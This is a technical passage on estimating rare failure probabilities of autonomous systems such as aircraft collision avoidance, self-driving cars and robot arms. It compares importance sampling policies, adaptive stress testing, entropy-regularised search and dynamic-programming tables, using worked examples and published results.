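| Physical arm | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

Failure rates fell in all five tests, but not all of the reduction came from the score. On Go2, just moving the gate's threshold after training cut the rate from 0.0243% to 0.0147%. The guided ManiSkill policy was trained for 17 rounds and the policy it was compared with for at most 12, although the guided policy already had the lower failure rate, 2.34%, after 12 rounds. On LIBERO, the confidence interval for the difference between the two gated policies includes zero.

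The Go2 and physical-arm rates are importance sampling estimates. At its original failure rate, Go2 would fail about once in 2,800 ordinary runs. The score only ranks scenarios, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of failure. Drawing scenarios in proportion to the score therefore doesn't reproduce the true mix of failures. The importance weights correct for this, and the proposal includes a small uniform share so that any candidate scenario can be drawn.

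Each policy had 50 trials at putting a banana on a plate with the physical arm. The weights were so uneven that the trials had an effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) of 12.44. The 95% intervals for the two gated policies, 1.3% to 6.6% and 4.6% to 13.1%, overlap. The weighting may still have been worthwhile, because an ordinary test would need roughly 140 trials to get an interval as narrow as the original policy's, which runs from 6.2% to 16.7%.

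Physical robots add another difficulty, because choosing the scenario doesn't determine the outcome. A banana that starts in the same place may land on the plate in one trial and on the floor in the next.

### When the next state stays random

In a simulator, the same thing happens if the next state s' is still random after the tester has chosen x. Let p(s'|s,x) be its distribution, and let Q(s,x) be the chance of eventual failure after x:

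Q(s,x) = Σ p(s'|s,x) v(s')

v(s) = Σ p(x|s) Q(s,x)

The failure distribution then splits into a factor for the start and two factors for every step:

f(τ) = [p(s₁)v(s₁)/μ] · Π [p(x|s)Q(s,x)/v(s)] · [p(s'|s,x)v(s')/Q(s,x)]

As before, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving p(τ)/μ for a failing run. The factor p(x|s)Q(s,x)/v(s) is a disturbance policy the tester can use. The final factor also shifts the transitions towards failure, and a tester who can't control the transitions can't apply it. If x determines s', then Q(s,x) = v(s'), the final factor is 1, and the policy is again the zero-variance policy. Otherwise, some runs will end safely under any disturbance policy, and the tester has to use a policy that is best in some weaker sense.

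One option is to get as close to f as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that governs the sample size in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result. Taking the logarithm of f(τ)/q(τ) and averaging over failing runs turns the product into a sum:

D = E[log(v(s₁)/μ)] + E[Σ log(p(x|s)Q(s,x) / (v(s)q(x|s)))] + E[Σ log(v(s')/Q(s,x))]

Only the middle term depends on the policy q. In a failing run that has reached s, the next disturbance is x with probability pQ/v, so the middle term averages the divergence of q from pQ/v over the states that failing runs visit. It is zero if q = pQ/v in those states and positive otherwise. The other two terms come from leaving the starts and transitions untilted. Corso and colleagues use the same formula pQ/v in their work on reinforcement learning, but they derive it only for transitions that the disturbance determines, an assumption they say "may not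 be true in general".

The other option is to minimise the variance of the estimate, and this leads to a different policy.

### A one-step example

Suppose a run has a single step with two equally likely disturbances. After the first, the system fails with probability 0.01, and after the second, with probability 0.0001. The tester chooses the disturbance but not whether the system then fails. Here μ = v = 0.00505.

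The rule pQ/v picks the riskier disturbance 99% of the time, and the sampled failure rate nearly doubles, from 0.505% to 0.990%. The precision of the estimate doesn't improve at all. A failing run has weight p/q, so the second moment of the estimate, meaning the average of its square over single runs, is

Σ q(x) Q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² = Σ p(x)² Q(x)/q(x)

Setting q = pQ/v makes the second moment Σ p(x)v, which equals v. Plain Monte Carlo has the same second moment because its outcomes are all 0 or 1. The two are equal whenever every disturbance in the set can lead to failure.

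By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ p²Q/q is at least (Σ p√Q)², with equality when q is proportional to p√Q. The square-root rule samples the riskier disturbance with probability 10/11, which gives a second moment of (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01)² = 0.003025.

| Rule | Chance of riskier disturbance | Sampled failure rate | Second moment | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary odds | 50% | 0.505% | 0.00505 | 19,700 |
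| pQ/v | 99.0% | 0.990% | 0.00505 | 19,700 |
| Square root | 90.9% | 0.910% | 0.003025 | 11,760 |

pQ/v rarely chooses the safer disturbance. A failure after that disturbance happens about once in a million runs and then has a weight of 50.5. A test of 20,000 runs has a 2% chance of including such a failure, which would add half of the true μ to the estimate. Without it, the estimates centre on a value 1% too low and look more precise than the variance implies. The divergence criterion is less sensitive than the variance to such rare events, which is why pQ/v does best on it, with an exp(D) of 105, compared with 111 for the square-root rule and 198 for plain simulation. A tester who would accept a small shortfall in most tests has some reason to use pQ/v, but the variance is the safer guide when missing a failure mode matters.

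Neither rule samples failures in their true proportions. In ordinary operation, the riskier disturbance causes 100 failures for each one the safer disturbance causes. The ratio is 10,000 to 1 among failures sampled with pQ/v and 1,000 to 1 among those sampled with the square-root rule. Anyone who wants to study typical failures therefore has to resample these runs in proportion to their weights.

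### The square-root rule in practice

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with starting states in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their tester could choose how a run began but could not set or observe the randomness that followed. They proved that drawing starting states in proportion to p(s₁)√v(s₁) gives the lowest variance. In the example with three margins, if the disturbances keep their ordinary probabilities, this rule starts 70% of runs at margin 1, 23% at margin 2 and 7% at margin 3. A relative error of 10% then takes about 1,380 runs, down from 2,310. Drawing starting states in proportion to p(s₁)v(s₁), which is optimal when combined with the zero-variance policy, does not reduce the number of runs here.

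Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated racing car on random tracks and a simulated humanoid that started in random postures and had to stay standing. To estimate v, they trained a network on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. This approach relies on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one. They also made the exponent adjustable, since a power other than one half may work better when the network's estimates are inaccurate.

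The failure search drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 5 episodes for the car, compared with 1,000 with random starts, and 33 for the humanoid, compared with 110,000. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence took 750 episodes for the car, compared with 11,000 in plain simulation, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. For the humanoid, the speed-up was 3,100-fold for finding a failure but only 34-fold for estimating the failure probability. The one-step example has a similar gap, since the rule that produces the most failures there does not reduce the variance.

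For runs with many steps, the answer comes from off-policy evaluation, a branch of reinforcement learning that estimates the average reward of one policy, the target policy, from data collected with another, the behaviour policy. In safety testing, the disturbance model is the target policy, the proposal is the behaviour policy, and the reward is 1 for a failure. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) showed that a well-chosen behaviour policy can give more precise estimates than running the target policy itself, and described a way to search for one without knowing the transition probabilities.

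Liu and colleagues derived the best behaviour policy as a formula. Let u(s,x) be the second moment of the rest of the estimate after x, meaning the average squared weight of everything still to come, with runs that end safely counting as zero. The least-variance policy is

q(x|s) ∝ p(x|s) √u(s,x)

Since u depends on how the tester will sample later steps, the calculation has to work backwards from the last step. Liu and colleagues write u as the sum of Q², the variance of v(s') over the random next state, and the average variance that remains once that state is known. When the disturbance determines the next state, both variances are zero under the best policy, so √u = Q and the formula gives the zero-variance policy. At the last step of a run with an uncontrolled outcome, u = Q, and the formula gives the square-root rule. Most systems fall between these two cases.

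Computing u requires the transition probabilities, which a black-box tester doesn't have. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a simpler policy, which is optimal for the current step if all later steps use the ordinary probabilities. Its u is the second moment of the outcome under those probabilities. When the outcome is whether a failure occurs, it is 0 or 1 and equals its own square, so u = Q and the policy is p√Q at every step. This policy never has a higher variance than plain simulation, but it can be far from optimal when the tester controls the transitions. In the safety-margin example, starting at margin 3, it shrinks the margin with probability 1, 0.515 and 0.502 at margins 3, 2 and 1. All runs still end in a collision, but their weights vary, so a relative error of 10% takes 174 runs instead of one.

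*Doubly Optimal Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this approach by subtracting a baseline, a prediction of the result, from the estimate. Only the part of Q that the baseline fails to predict then affects the choice of disturbances. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts the approach to discounted rewards and uses it in training, where noisy estimates make learning unstable.

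*Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) studies the same issue in simulators that give different results for the same input. One response is to run each input several times, as in an estimator from *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018). The share of failures in n runs after x has a second moment of Q² + Q(1−Q)/n, so the best proposal is proportional to p times the square root of that moment. With one run, this is the square-root rule, and as n grows it approaches pQ/v. But repetition doesn't save any runs in the one-step example. With 100 runs per disturbance, a relative error of 10% takes 124 draws of the disturbance, or 12,400 runs in total. Repeating only makes sense if setting up a new input takes a lot of time or computation.

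Where the simulator allows it, a better remedy is to turn its internal randomness into disturbances. If the simulator draws another driver's reaction time from a known distribution, the tester can control that draw and change its probabilities, as with a sensor error. In the one-step example, a single run would be enough if the tester controlled the outcome as well as the disturbance. Corso and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the variance of the estimate falls as the disturbances gain more influence over the transitions. But every random quantity adds a dimension to the disturbance, and their own learning algorithms failed in early trials with high-dimensional disturbances.

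### Enlarging the state

Everything so far also assumes that the state contains whatever affects the chance of failure. If the truck's planner smooths its last ten position readings, two runs with the same vehicle positions may have different failure probabilities because the planner's estimates of the gap differ. The tester can fix this by adding the planner's smoothed estimate to the state, or the last ten readings if the planner is a black box.

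Suppose that, in the lane with two barriers, part of the state is hidden, so the tester sees how far the vehicle is from the barrier but not which side it is on. Among failing runs at any given distance, half are on the left and half on the right, so the best policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence pushes left or right with equal probability. This is the fixed rule that needed about 475 runs for a relative error of 10%. Adding one bit for the side reduces that to a single run. The tester doesn't have to get this bit from the simulator, because the first push determines it.

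Corso and colleagues add a clock to the state to handle the time limit of their pendulum runs. Suppose the safety-margin run starts at margin 3 and stops after three steps. A collision then requires the margin to shrink at every step, so μ falls from 1/820 to 1/1,000. The old policy, which has no clock, sometimes lets the margin grow, so only 82% of its runs end in collision, each with a weight of 1/820, and a relative error of 10% takes 22 runs. With the steps remaining added to the state, the policy shrinks the margin at every step, and one run is enough.

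Some failure rules depend on the history of a run, not just its latest state. The quadrotor that Dietrich and colleagues tested has to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres throughout, so its state must include the elapsed time. If the truck fails by staying within two metres of another vehicle for a full second, the state must include a counter of how long it has been that close. For failures that depend on a sum over the run, such as total braking, Corso and colleagues add a running total to the state. Sensor errors that persist from one step to the next can be handled the same way, by including the previous error.

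These additions multiply the size of a table of v. For the left turn, Corso and colleagues divided position and speed into 15 values each. With two lanes and a turn signal, this gave 900 states per vehicle, or 810,000 combinations for two vehicles. A clock with 100 steps would raise this to 81 million, and adding a counter with ten levels would raise it to 810 million. A neural network doesn't need such a table, but it has to learn from failing runs that differ in more ways.

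A tester can also deliberately leave a source of randomness outside the policy's control. The estimate stays unbiased, as it does with any proposal that can produce every failure, but it requires more runs.

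## Sampling failures and searching for the likeliest one

Adaptive stress testing, which was used in safety validation before the zero-variance policy, steers a simulation towards failure one disturbance at a time. It trains an adversary to choose the disturbances, but its goal is to find the single most likely failure. It can use the same simulator and the same p(x|s) as the zero-variance policy, and the two methods' equations differ by one operation.

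### Rewards for likely failures

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets up the search as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state s, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent is the adversary, and its action is the disturbance x. The reward for each disturbance is log p(x|s). At the end of the run, a failure adds a constant of zero or more to the total reward, while a safe ending subtracts the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. Reinforcement learning improves the agent's choices by trial and error to maximize the total reward.

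Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one. The penalty for a safe ending has to be large enough that this run outscores every safe run. In the safety-margin example, the most likely safe run has probability 0.9 and the most likely collision 0.001. If the reward for a collision is zero, any penalty below log 900, or about 6.8, leaves the safe run with the better score. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) gives the general form of the penalty as a constant plus an optional term that separates better safe runs from worse ones. The miss distance is one such term, and it guides the search before the first failure is found.

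Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software supplied as a compiled program whose internal state they could not observe. They therefore let the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at every step. Each seed determines the disturbance, so the same list of seeds always reproduces the same run. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences, simulates high-scoring branches more often, and finishes each run with random seeds.

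### The case for one failure

Lee and colleagues argue that finding an arbitrary failure is of little use, because "in many domains failures can almost always be reached". For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any planner to respond. Ranking failures by probability favours the ones that matter in operation, and the list of seeds lets engineers replay a run, analyse it, and try it again after a fix.

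They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran 100 searches with two aircraft, starting from different positions and using 2,000 simulated runs per search, and 18 of the searches found a near collision. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found one. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

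ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in one three-aircraft failure each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this design flaw and were working on it. Other failures were harder to act on, such as those in which an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Earlier warnings would prevent some of these collisions but would also cause more unnecessary alerts, and Lee and colleagues write that the designer must weigh the probabilities of the various scenarios. That requires the total probability of all such manoeuvres, which can't be found from the likeliest one alone.

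Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The disturbances were the pedestrians' accelerations and the car's sensor errors. In one scenario, the car hit a pedestrian who simply kept walking, because the driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The obvious fix is to make the model account for pedestrians before they step into the road. In the other two scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, and Koren and colleagues concede that the designer learns nothing from these collisions about how to improve the car.

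Their reward also measures probability only loosely. It uses −log(1+M) in place of log p(x|s), where M is the size of the disturbance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance). For a normal distribution, the log-probability falls by M²/2. Three jolts of size 2 therefore lower it by 6 in total, while one jolt of size 4 lowers it by 8, so the three are about 7.4 times as probable. The substitute reward deducts 3.3 for the three jolts and 1.6 for the one, so it ranks the single jolt higher. An adversary trained on this reward tends towards brief, violent disturbances and may miss the most likely failure.

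### A maximum in place of a sum

Let m(s) be the probability of the likeliest way to fail from state s. When the disturbance determines the next state, m and v follow almost the same recursion:

m(s) = max p(x|s) m(s'), taking the largest value over all disturbances x

v(s) = Σ p(x|s) v(s'), summing over all disturbances x

Both equal 1 at a failure and 0 at a safe end state. Taking logarithms of the first line gives the equation that adaptive stress testing solves, in which a state's value is the highest total reward still obtainable from it.

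In the safety-margin example, the most likely failure is the direct collision. It accounts for 82% of the failure probability, so an engineer who studies only that run learns most of how the system fails.

Suppose a system can fail along one path with probability 10⁻⁶ or along any of a thousand others with probability 5×10⁻⁷ each. The total failure probability is 10⁻⁶ + 1,000 × 5×10⁻⁷ = 5.01×10⁻⁴, and the likeliest path accounts for 0.2% of it. A perfect search returns this path every time, while the zero-variance policy produces it once in 501 runs on average.

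How much this matters depends on how many failure paths each repair removes. If the thousand paths share one cause, a team that fixes the lone path will find one of the thousand in its next search, and the second repair will remove nearly all the risk. If each path needs its own repair, the team needs about 500 rounds of searching and fixing to halve the failure probability.

The maximum can also serve as a rough guess for v, as in L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's work on repairable machines. Suppose the first disturbance determines whether the system takes the lone path or one of the thousand, and a later one determines which of the thousand. A policy built from m takes the lone path in two-thirds of runs, far more than its true share of failures. But every run fails, and the importance weights correct the proportions, so about 200 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with about 200,000 for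 plain Monte Carlo.

With continuous disturbances, every individual run has probability zero, so the search ranks runs by probability density. The run with the highest density can look very different from the failures that occur in operation. Suppose a run has 400 independent sensor errors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if their average reaches 0.25. This happens about three times in ten million runs. In the likeliest failure, every error is exactly 0.25, whereas in a typical failure the errors scatter as widely as in any other run and average just above 0.25. The cause is easier to see in the likeliest failure because it leaves out the irrelevant noise, but an engineer would have to average the errors in a recorded failure to see the steady offset.

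Koren and colleagues saw a version of this when they compared two search methods. The tree search drew its disturbances from seeds and couldn't remove small errors unrelated to the collision. In the first scenario it scored −131, of which 60 came from those errors. A neural network, which chose the disturbances directly, left out most of them and scored −62.

### The least improbable way to force a failure

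The zero-variance policy is itself the solution of an optimisation problem, one that differs from adaptive stress testing by a single term. Let q be the distribution of runs under any disturbance policy that always causes a failure. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary operation is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log(q(τ)/p(τ))

Every run under q fails, and for a failing run p(τ) = μf(τ). Substituting this gives

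KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log(q(τ)/f(τ)) − log μ = KL(q‖f) − log μ

The term −log μ is the same for every such policy, and KL(q‖f) is zero when q = f and positive otherwise. The zero-variance policy therefore has the smallest divergence from ordinary operation of all the policies that always fail, and that divergence equals −log μ.

This is a problem in KL-regularised control, where a controller must reach a goal and is penalised for every departure from a default behaviour. Here the goal is failure, the default is the disturbance model, and the penalty for choosing x in state s is log(q(x|s)/p(x|s)). The lowest possible average penalty from state s onward is −log v(s). In the safety-margin example the total is log 820, or 6.71. The first step must shrink the margin, so the probability of shrinking it rises from 0.1 to 1, which adds a penalty of log 10 = 2.30. The remaining 4.41 is log 82, the penalty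 from margin 2 onward.

The penalty for a policy that always takes the direct collision is 6.91, only slightly more. In the example with a thousand paths, the penalty for always taking the lone path is 13.8, compared with 7.6 for the zero-variance policy.

Since KL(q‖f) is never negative, exp(−KL(q‖p)) is never larger than μ. Any policy that always fails therefore gives a lower bound on the failure probability, and so does the probability of a single failing run. For the lone path, the bound is 10⁻⁶, and the true failure probability is about 500 times as high. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

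### Adding entropy to the reward

The entropy of q, H(q) = −Σ q(τ) log q(τ), measures how varied its runs are. It is zero for a policy that always produces the same run. Splitting the logarithm in the divergence gives

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log p(τ) + H(q)

Once adaptive stress testing has found a failure, it maximises the first term on the right, the average log-probability of the runs. If the entropy is added with a weight of one and every run must still fail, the goal becomes minimising KL(q‖p), and the best policy is the zero-variance policy.

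Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning already adds such a term to the reward, usually to keep an agent exploring. With a general weight α, the best q gives each failing run a probability proportional to p(τ) to the power 1/α. One recursion covers all positive weights:

v_α(s) = [Σ (p(x|s) v_α(s'))^(1/α)]^α

With α = 1, this is the recursion for v. As α shrinks towards zero, the largest term dominates and v_α approaches m. A small α concentrates the policy on the most likely failures, while an α above one makes improbable failures more common than they should be.

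| Entropy weight α | Share of direct collision, safety margin | Share of lone path, thousand-path example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.14% |

In the safety-margin example, no policy is best when the weight is above about 3.5, because adding another detour always gains more entropy than it loses in log-probability.

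Sampling from f this way requires keeping the reward in its original units. Dividing all rewards by ten, a common step to stabilise training, has the same effect as raising the entropy weight to ten. Replacing log p(x|s) with a distance also changes the sampled distribution.

The penalty for safe endings is less harmful because it makes failures more frequent while keeping them in their true proportions. With entropy weight one and a finite penalty C, a fraction μ/(μ + (1−μ)e^(−C)) of runs fail under the best policy. For μ = 10⁻⁵, a penalty of 11.5 makes half of the runs fail and a penalty of 16 makes 99% fail. A miss distance that applies only to safe runs also preserves the proportions among failures.

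### Why the adversary settles on one failure

Without the entropy term, the reward doesn't encourage variety. An average can't exceed its largest value, so a mixture of failures can't score higher than the likeliest failure repeated. Even when a pendulum is equally likely to fall left or right, an adversary that always pushes it left gets the full reward. In Corso and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning, adaptive stress testing concentrated on one way for a pendulum to fall.

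Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, compared how well different methods cover a system's failures. They collected 1,000 true failures of each test system through long plain simulations and counted how many had at least one generated run close to them. On a simulated lunar lander, 91% of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, but they covered only 3% of the true failures. On an F-16 autopilot that should avoid hitting the ground, 41% of its runs failed and they covered 0.2%. Their own generative model, trained to sample from f, covered 88% of the true failures on the lander and 98% on the F-16, with failure rates of 67% and 69%.

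The lander can drift off its pad in two directions, so an adversary that finds one misses the other. Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups among the disturbances that crash the F-16, so there the adversary seems to have missed variation within one failure mode. Its failure rate also varied greatly among the five training runs, so part of the low coverage may come from runs in which training didn't work.

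The entropy term fixes the objective, but a trained policy can still miss a failure mode while raising the objective only slightly. If q matches f except that it leaves out some failures, and the remaining failures have total probability c under f, then KL(q‖f) = −log c. For the invented truck, whose collisions are 90% drift and 10% sudden error, leaving out the sudden errors raises the objective from 11.51 to 11.62. Noise in training can easily hide a difference that small. The opposite divergence, KL(f‖q), becomes infinite when q leaves out a failure mode. Methods that train a policy on weighted samples try to reduce this divergence, but they can use only the failures they have sampled.

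### What diversity bonuses repair

A tester can also reward the adversary directly for finding new kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and searched for 25 failures. With the plain reward, all 25 were of one type, in which a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They then added a bonus for each failure, based on the average distance between its paths and those of the failures found so far.

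| Failure type | Plain reward | With diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake for pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to first | 0 | 6 |

The bonus exposed two real weaknesses of the driving model within the same number of search iterations. The counts in the last column don't measure how often each type would happen, because they depend on the size of the bonus and on how the tester measures distance. Two failures with similar paths count as similar even if one comes from a sensor error and the other from a pedestrian's sudden turn. With entropy weight one, a fixed bonus b(τ) would multiply each failure's relative frequency by exp(b(τ)), and the tester could correct for it by weighting. Here the bonus changes as the list of failures grows, so no single correction applies.

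The same work tried a different remedy for collisions that no car could avoid. It counted a collision as a failure only if the car had violated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules, for more than a fixed fraction of the run. In most of the collisions the adversary then produced, the car behaved improperly for over a quarter of the time. This remedy works equally well for sampling because it changes only which runs count as failures. The tester computes v for the new failure set, and the policy samples those failures in their true proportions.

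Adaptive stress testing is often enough for a team early in development, when almost any plausible failure leads to a repair, and it doesn't need v. Searching from many starting positions, as in the ACAS X tests, gives more varied failures than a single search. A team deciding which of several known faults to fix first needs samples from f instead. The commercial truck study sampled whole noise sequences to look for varied collisions, while the zero-variance policy requires v or a good approximation to it.

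## Computing failure probabilities backward from failure

When a simulation has few enough states, a tester can calculate the failure probability v for all of them before running any tests. The method is dynamic programming, which solves the last steps of a problem first and uses those answers to solve the earlier ones. The tester first sets v to 1 for every failure state and 0 for every other state, then applies the recursion v(s) = Σ p(x|s)v(s') to each state from which a run continues. The tester repeats this sweep until no value changes by more than a small tolerance.

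For the safety-margin example, with its 0.1 chance of shrinking at each step, the sweeps give these values:

| Sweep | v(1) | v(2) | v(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.109 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.1106 | 0.0118 | 0.00118 |
| 9 | 0.11096 | 0.01218 | 0.001218 |
| Exact | 0.11098 | 0.01220 | 0.001220 |

If the tester starts the undecided states at 0, the table contains the chance of failing within k steps after k sweeps, so its values are never too high. If the tester starts them at 1, the values are never too low. Doing both gives a range that contains the true failure probability.

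The tolerance has to be far smaller than the failure probability of the starting state. With a tolerance of 0.02, the calculation would stop after the second sweep, in which the largest change is 0.01, and v(3) would still be zero.

The order of the updates affects the speed of the computation. If a tester works outward from the collision and uses each new value as soon as it is computed, a single sweep gives 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the same values as the direct-path guesses that already made a good policy. If the state includes a clock, one pass from the last time step to the first gives the exact failure probabilities, because every disturbance leads to a state with less time remaining.

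### Why rarity doesn't raise the cost

A forward run reaches a failure only if a series of unlikely disturbances happens to occur. A sweep multiplies by the probabilities of those disturbances, which takes the same amount of computation whether a probability is 0.9 or 0.001. Suppose the margin shrank with probability 0.001 at each step. Plain simulation would need about a billion runs per collision, but the third sweep would already give v(3) = 10⁻⁹. Corso and colleagues say they used dynamic programming in their study of a left turn because it can start at a failure and work back to what led to it.

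The sweeps also start from all the failure states at once. In the lane with two barriers, both sides get positive values in the first sweep, so the resulting policy covers both, unlike a search or a fixed tilt that covers only one.

Filling in the table takes one simulation step for each combination of state and disturbance. The tester has to put the simulator and the system under test into that state, apply the disturbance and record the next state. The sweeps then use the stored results and need no further simulation. If the system includes a commercial planner that remembers past sensor readings, the tester may have no way to set that memory. Plain simulation only requires the planner to start normally.

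### States between the grid points

Positions and speeds are continuous, so no table can list them all. The usual solution is to compute v at the points of a grid and interpolate between them. With one variable, the value at a state a quarter of the way from one grid point to the next is three quarters of the first point's value plus one quarter of the second's. With several variables, the state lies in a box whose corners are grid points, and its value is an average of the corner values, with nearer corners weighted more.

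A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, or 1,024 for ten variables. Splitting each box into triangular pieces leaves only d + 1 corners per piece, or 11, but the result is often less accurate at the same grid spacing.

Interpolation can badly overstate small failure probabilities. Suppose the grid in the safety-margin example has no point at margin 2, so the tester uses the average of v(1) and v(3) there. The recursion becomes

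v(3) = 0.1 × [v(1) + v(3)]/2

v(1) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [v(1) + v(3)]/2

The solution is v(1) = 0.19 and v(3) = 0.01. The true v(3) is 1/820, so the table's value is 8.2 times the true one. In effect, a vehicle that reaches margin 2 jumps to margin 1 or margin 3 with equal probability, and the jump to margin 1 brings it closer to a collision without any disturbance. The table also overestimates v wherever v falls steeply with distance from failure, because a straight line between two grid points then lies above the true curve.

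The policy built from this table works well, even though the table's estimate of μ is wrong by a factor of eight and further sweeps will not correct it. The policy depends only on the ratios between the values of the next states available from each state. Multiplying every value by 8.2 would not change it, because the factor cancels when the tester rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The ratios in this table are also wrong, but by less. The policy shrinks the margin with probability 1, 0.68 and 0.53 at margins 3, 2 and 1, and every run still ends in a collision. With importance weights, about 98 runs estimate μ to within 10%, compared with 81,900 runs of plain simulation.

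### Aircraft on converging paths

Aviation researchers used such tables ten years before the left-turn study. Corso and colleagues cite *Improved Monte Carlo Sampling for Conflict Probability Estimation* (2010) as a forerunner, in which Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams used dynamic programming to estimate the probability of failure. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues described a calculation of this kind in detail in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010). They wanted to improve TCAS, the system on large transport aircraft that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. One way to decide when to warn a pilot is to estimate the probability of a conflict. An estimate that is too high causes false alarms, while one that is too low makes the warning late or prevents it altogether.

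The simplified model had two aircraft approaching each other. A conflict occurred if they were within 100 feet vertically at the moment of closest horizontal approach. The state consisted of the altitude difference, the time left until that moment, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the status of any warning. Every second, each aircraft received a random vertical acceleration with a standard deviation of 1 foot per second squared.

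The grid had 21 values for each of the four numerical variables and 11 for the warning, or 2.14 million states. A desktop computer could complete a calculation on this grid within seconds. To average over the random accelerations, Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a few carefully chosen, weighted accelerations and interpolated v at each resulting state.

They also derived the zero-variance policy for redrawing the accelerations in simulation. In practice they used a normal distribution with approximately that policy's mean and the ordinary spread. One version used v from the table, and the other used v from a formula that simplifies the aircraft's motion.

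Kochenderfer and colleagues found that importance sampling converged fastest in all the cases they compared, and that the version based on the formula had the lowest standard error. The formula was inaccurate once a pilot had received a warning, but importance sampling based on it still gave good estimates. The estimates read directly from the table were sometimes poor, which the researchers attributed to the coarse grid.

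One of their test cases shows how this can happen. The aircraft start at the same altitude with 20 seconds to go, one climbing at 1,000 feet per minute and the other flying level. The probability of conflict is around one in a thousand, because a steady climb leaves them 333 feet apart. The climb adds about 17 feet to the altitude difference each second, but the grid levels are 100 feet apart. Interpolation therefore treats each second as a one-in-six chance of jumping 100 feet and a five-in-six chance of not moving. Even without random accelerations, the chance of never jumping in 20 seconds is (5/6)²⁰, or 2.6%, so this error alone is many times larger than the probability the table should give.

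A finer grid made the estimates more accurate but needed many more states. Halving the spacing for altitude and both vertical speeds would raise the total from 2.14 million to 15.9 million. A tester interested in only one starting position can skip the states that no run from there can reach. Across 10,000 random starting positions in this model, runs from a single position could reach 39% of the grid on average.

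### A left turn across traffic

Corso and colleagues applied the method to a car waiting to turn left onto a two-lane road. This car, the system under test, must give way to traffic already on the road. It follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Under an added rule for the junction, the car calculates how long it needs to cross and brakes if another car would be in the junction at that time. The rule relies on the other cars' current speeds and turn signals, so it can fail if one of them suddenly accelerates or signals misleadingly.

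Each vehicle has 900 possible states, made up of its position, speed, lane and turn signal. The other cars follow the same driving rules, but at every time step of 0.18 seconds they can receive one of seven disturbances:

| Disturbance to another car | Probability per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Slow down by an extra 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Slow down by an extra 3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Speed up by an extra 1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
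| Speed up by an extra 3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Switch the turn signal on or off | 0.001 |
| Change its mind about turning | 0.001 |

Corso and colleagues had no driving data for these probabilities, so they simply made larger disturbances rarer.

They compared their policy with three alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation used the probabilities in the table. Uniform sampling made all the disturbances equally likely. The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusted the probabilities to fit the failures it had found.

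### Results with two cars

With one other car on the road and a range of starting conditions, the results were:

| Method | Sampled failure rate | Log-likelihood of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.008 ± 0.003 | −0.311 ± 0.029 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.050 ± 0.007 | −5.291 ± 0.065 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 ± 0.003 | −0.452 ± 0.038 |
| Dynamic programming | 0.167 ± 0.012 | −0.656 ± 0.021 |

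In one of the collisions found, the other car accelerated early, after the car under test had judged that it had time to cross.

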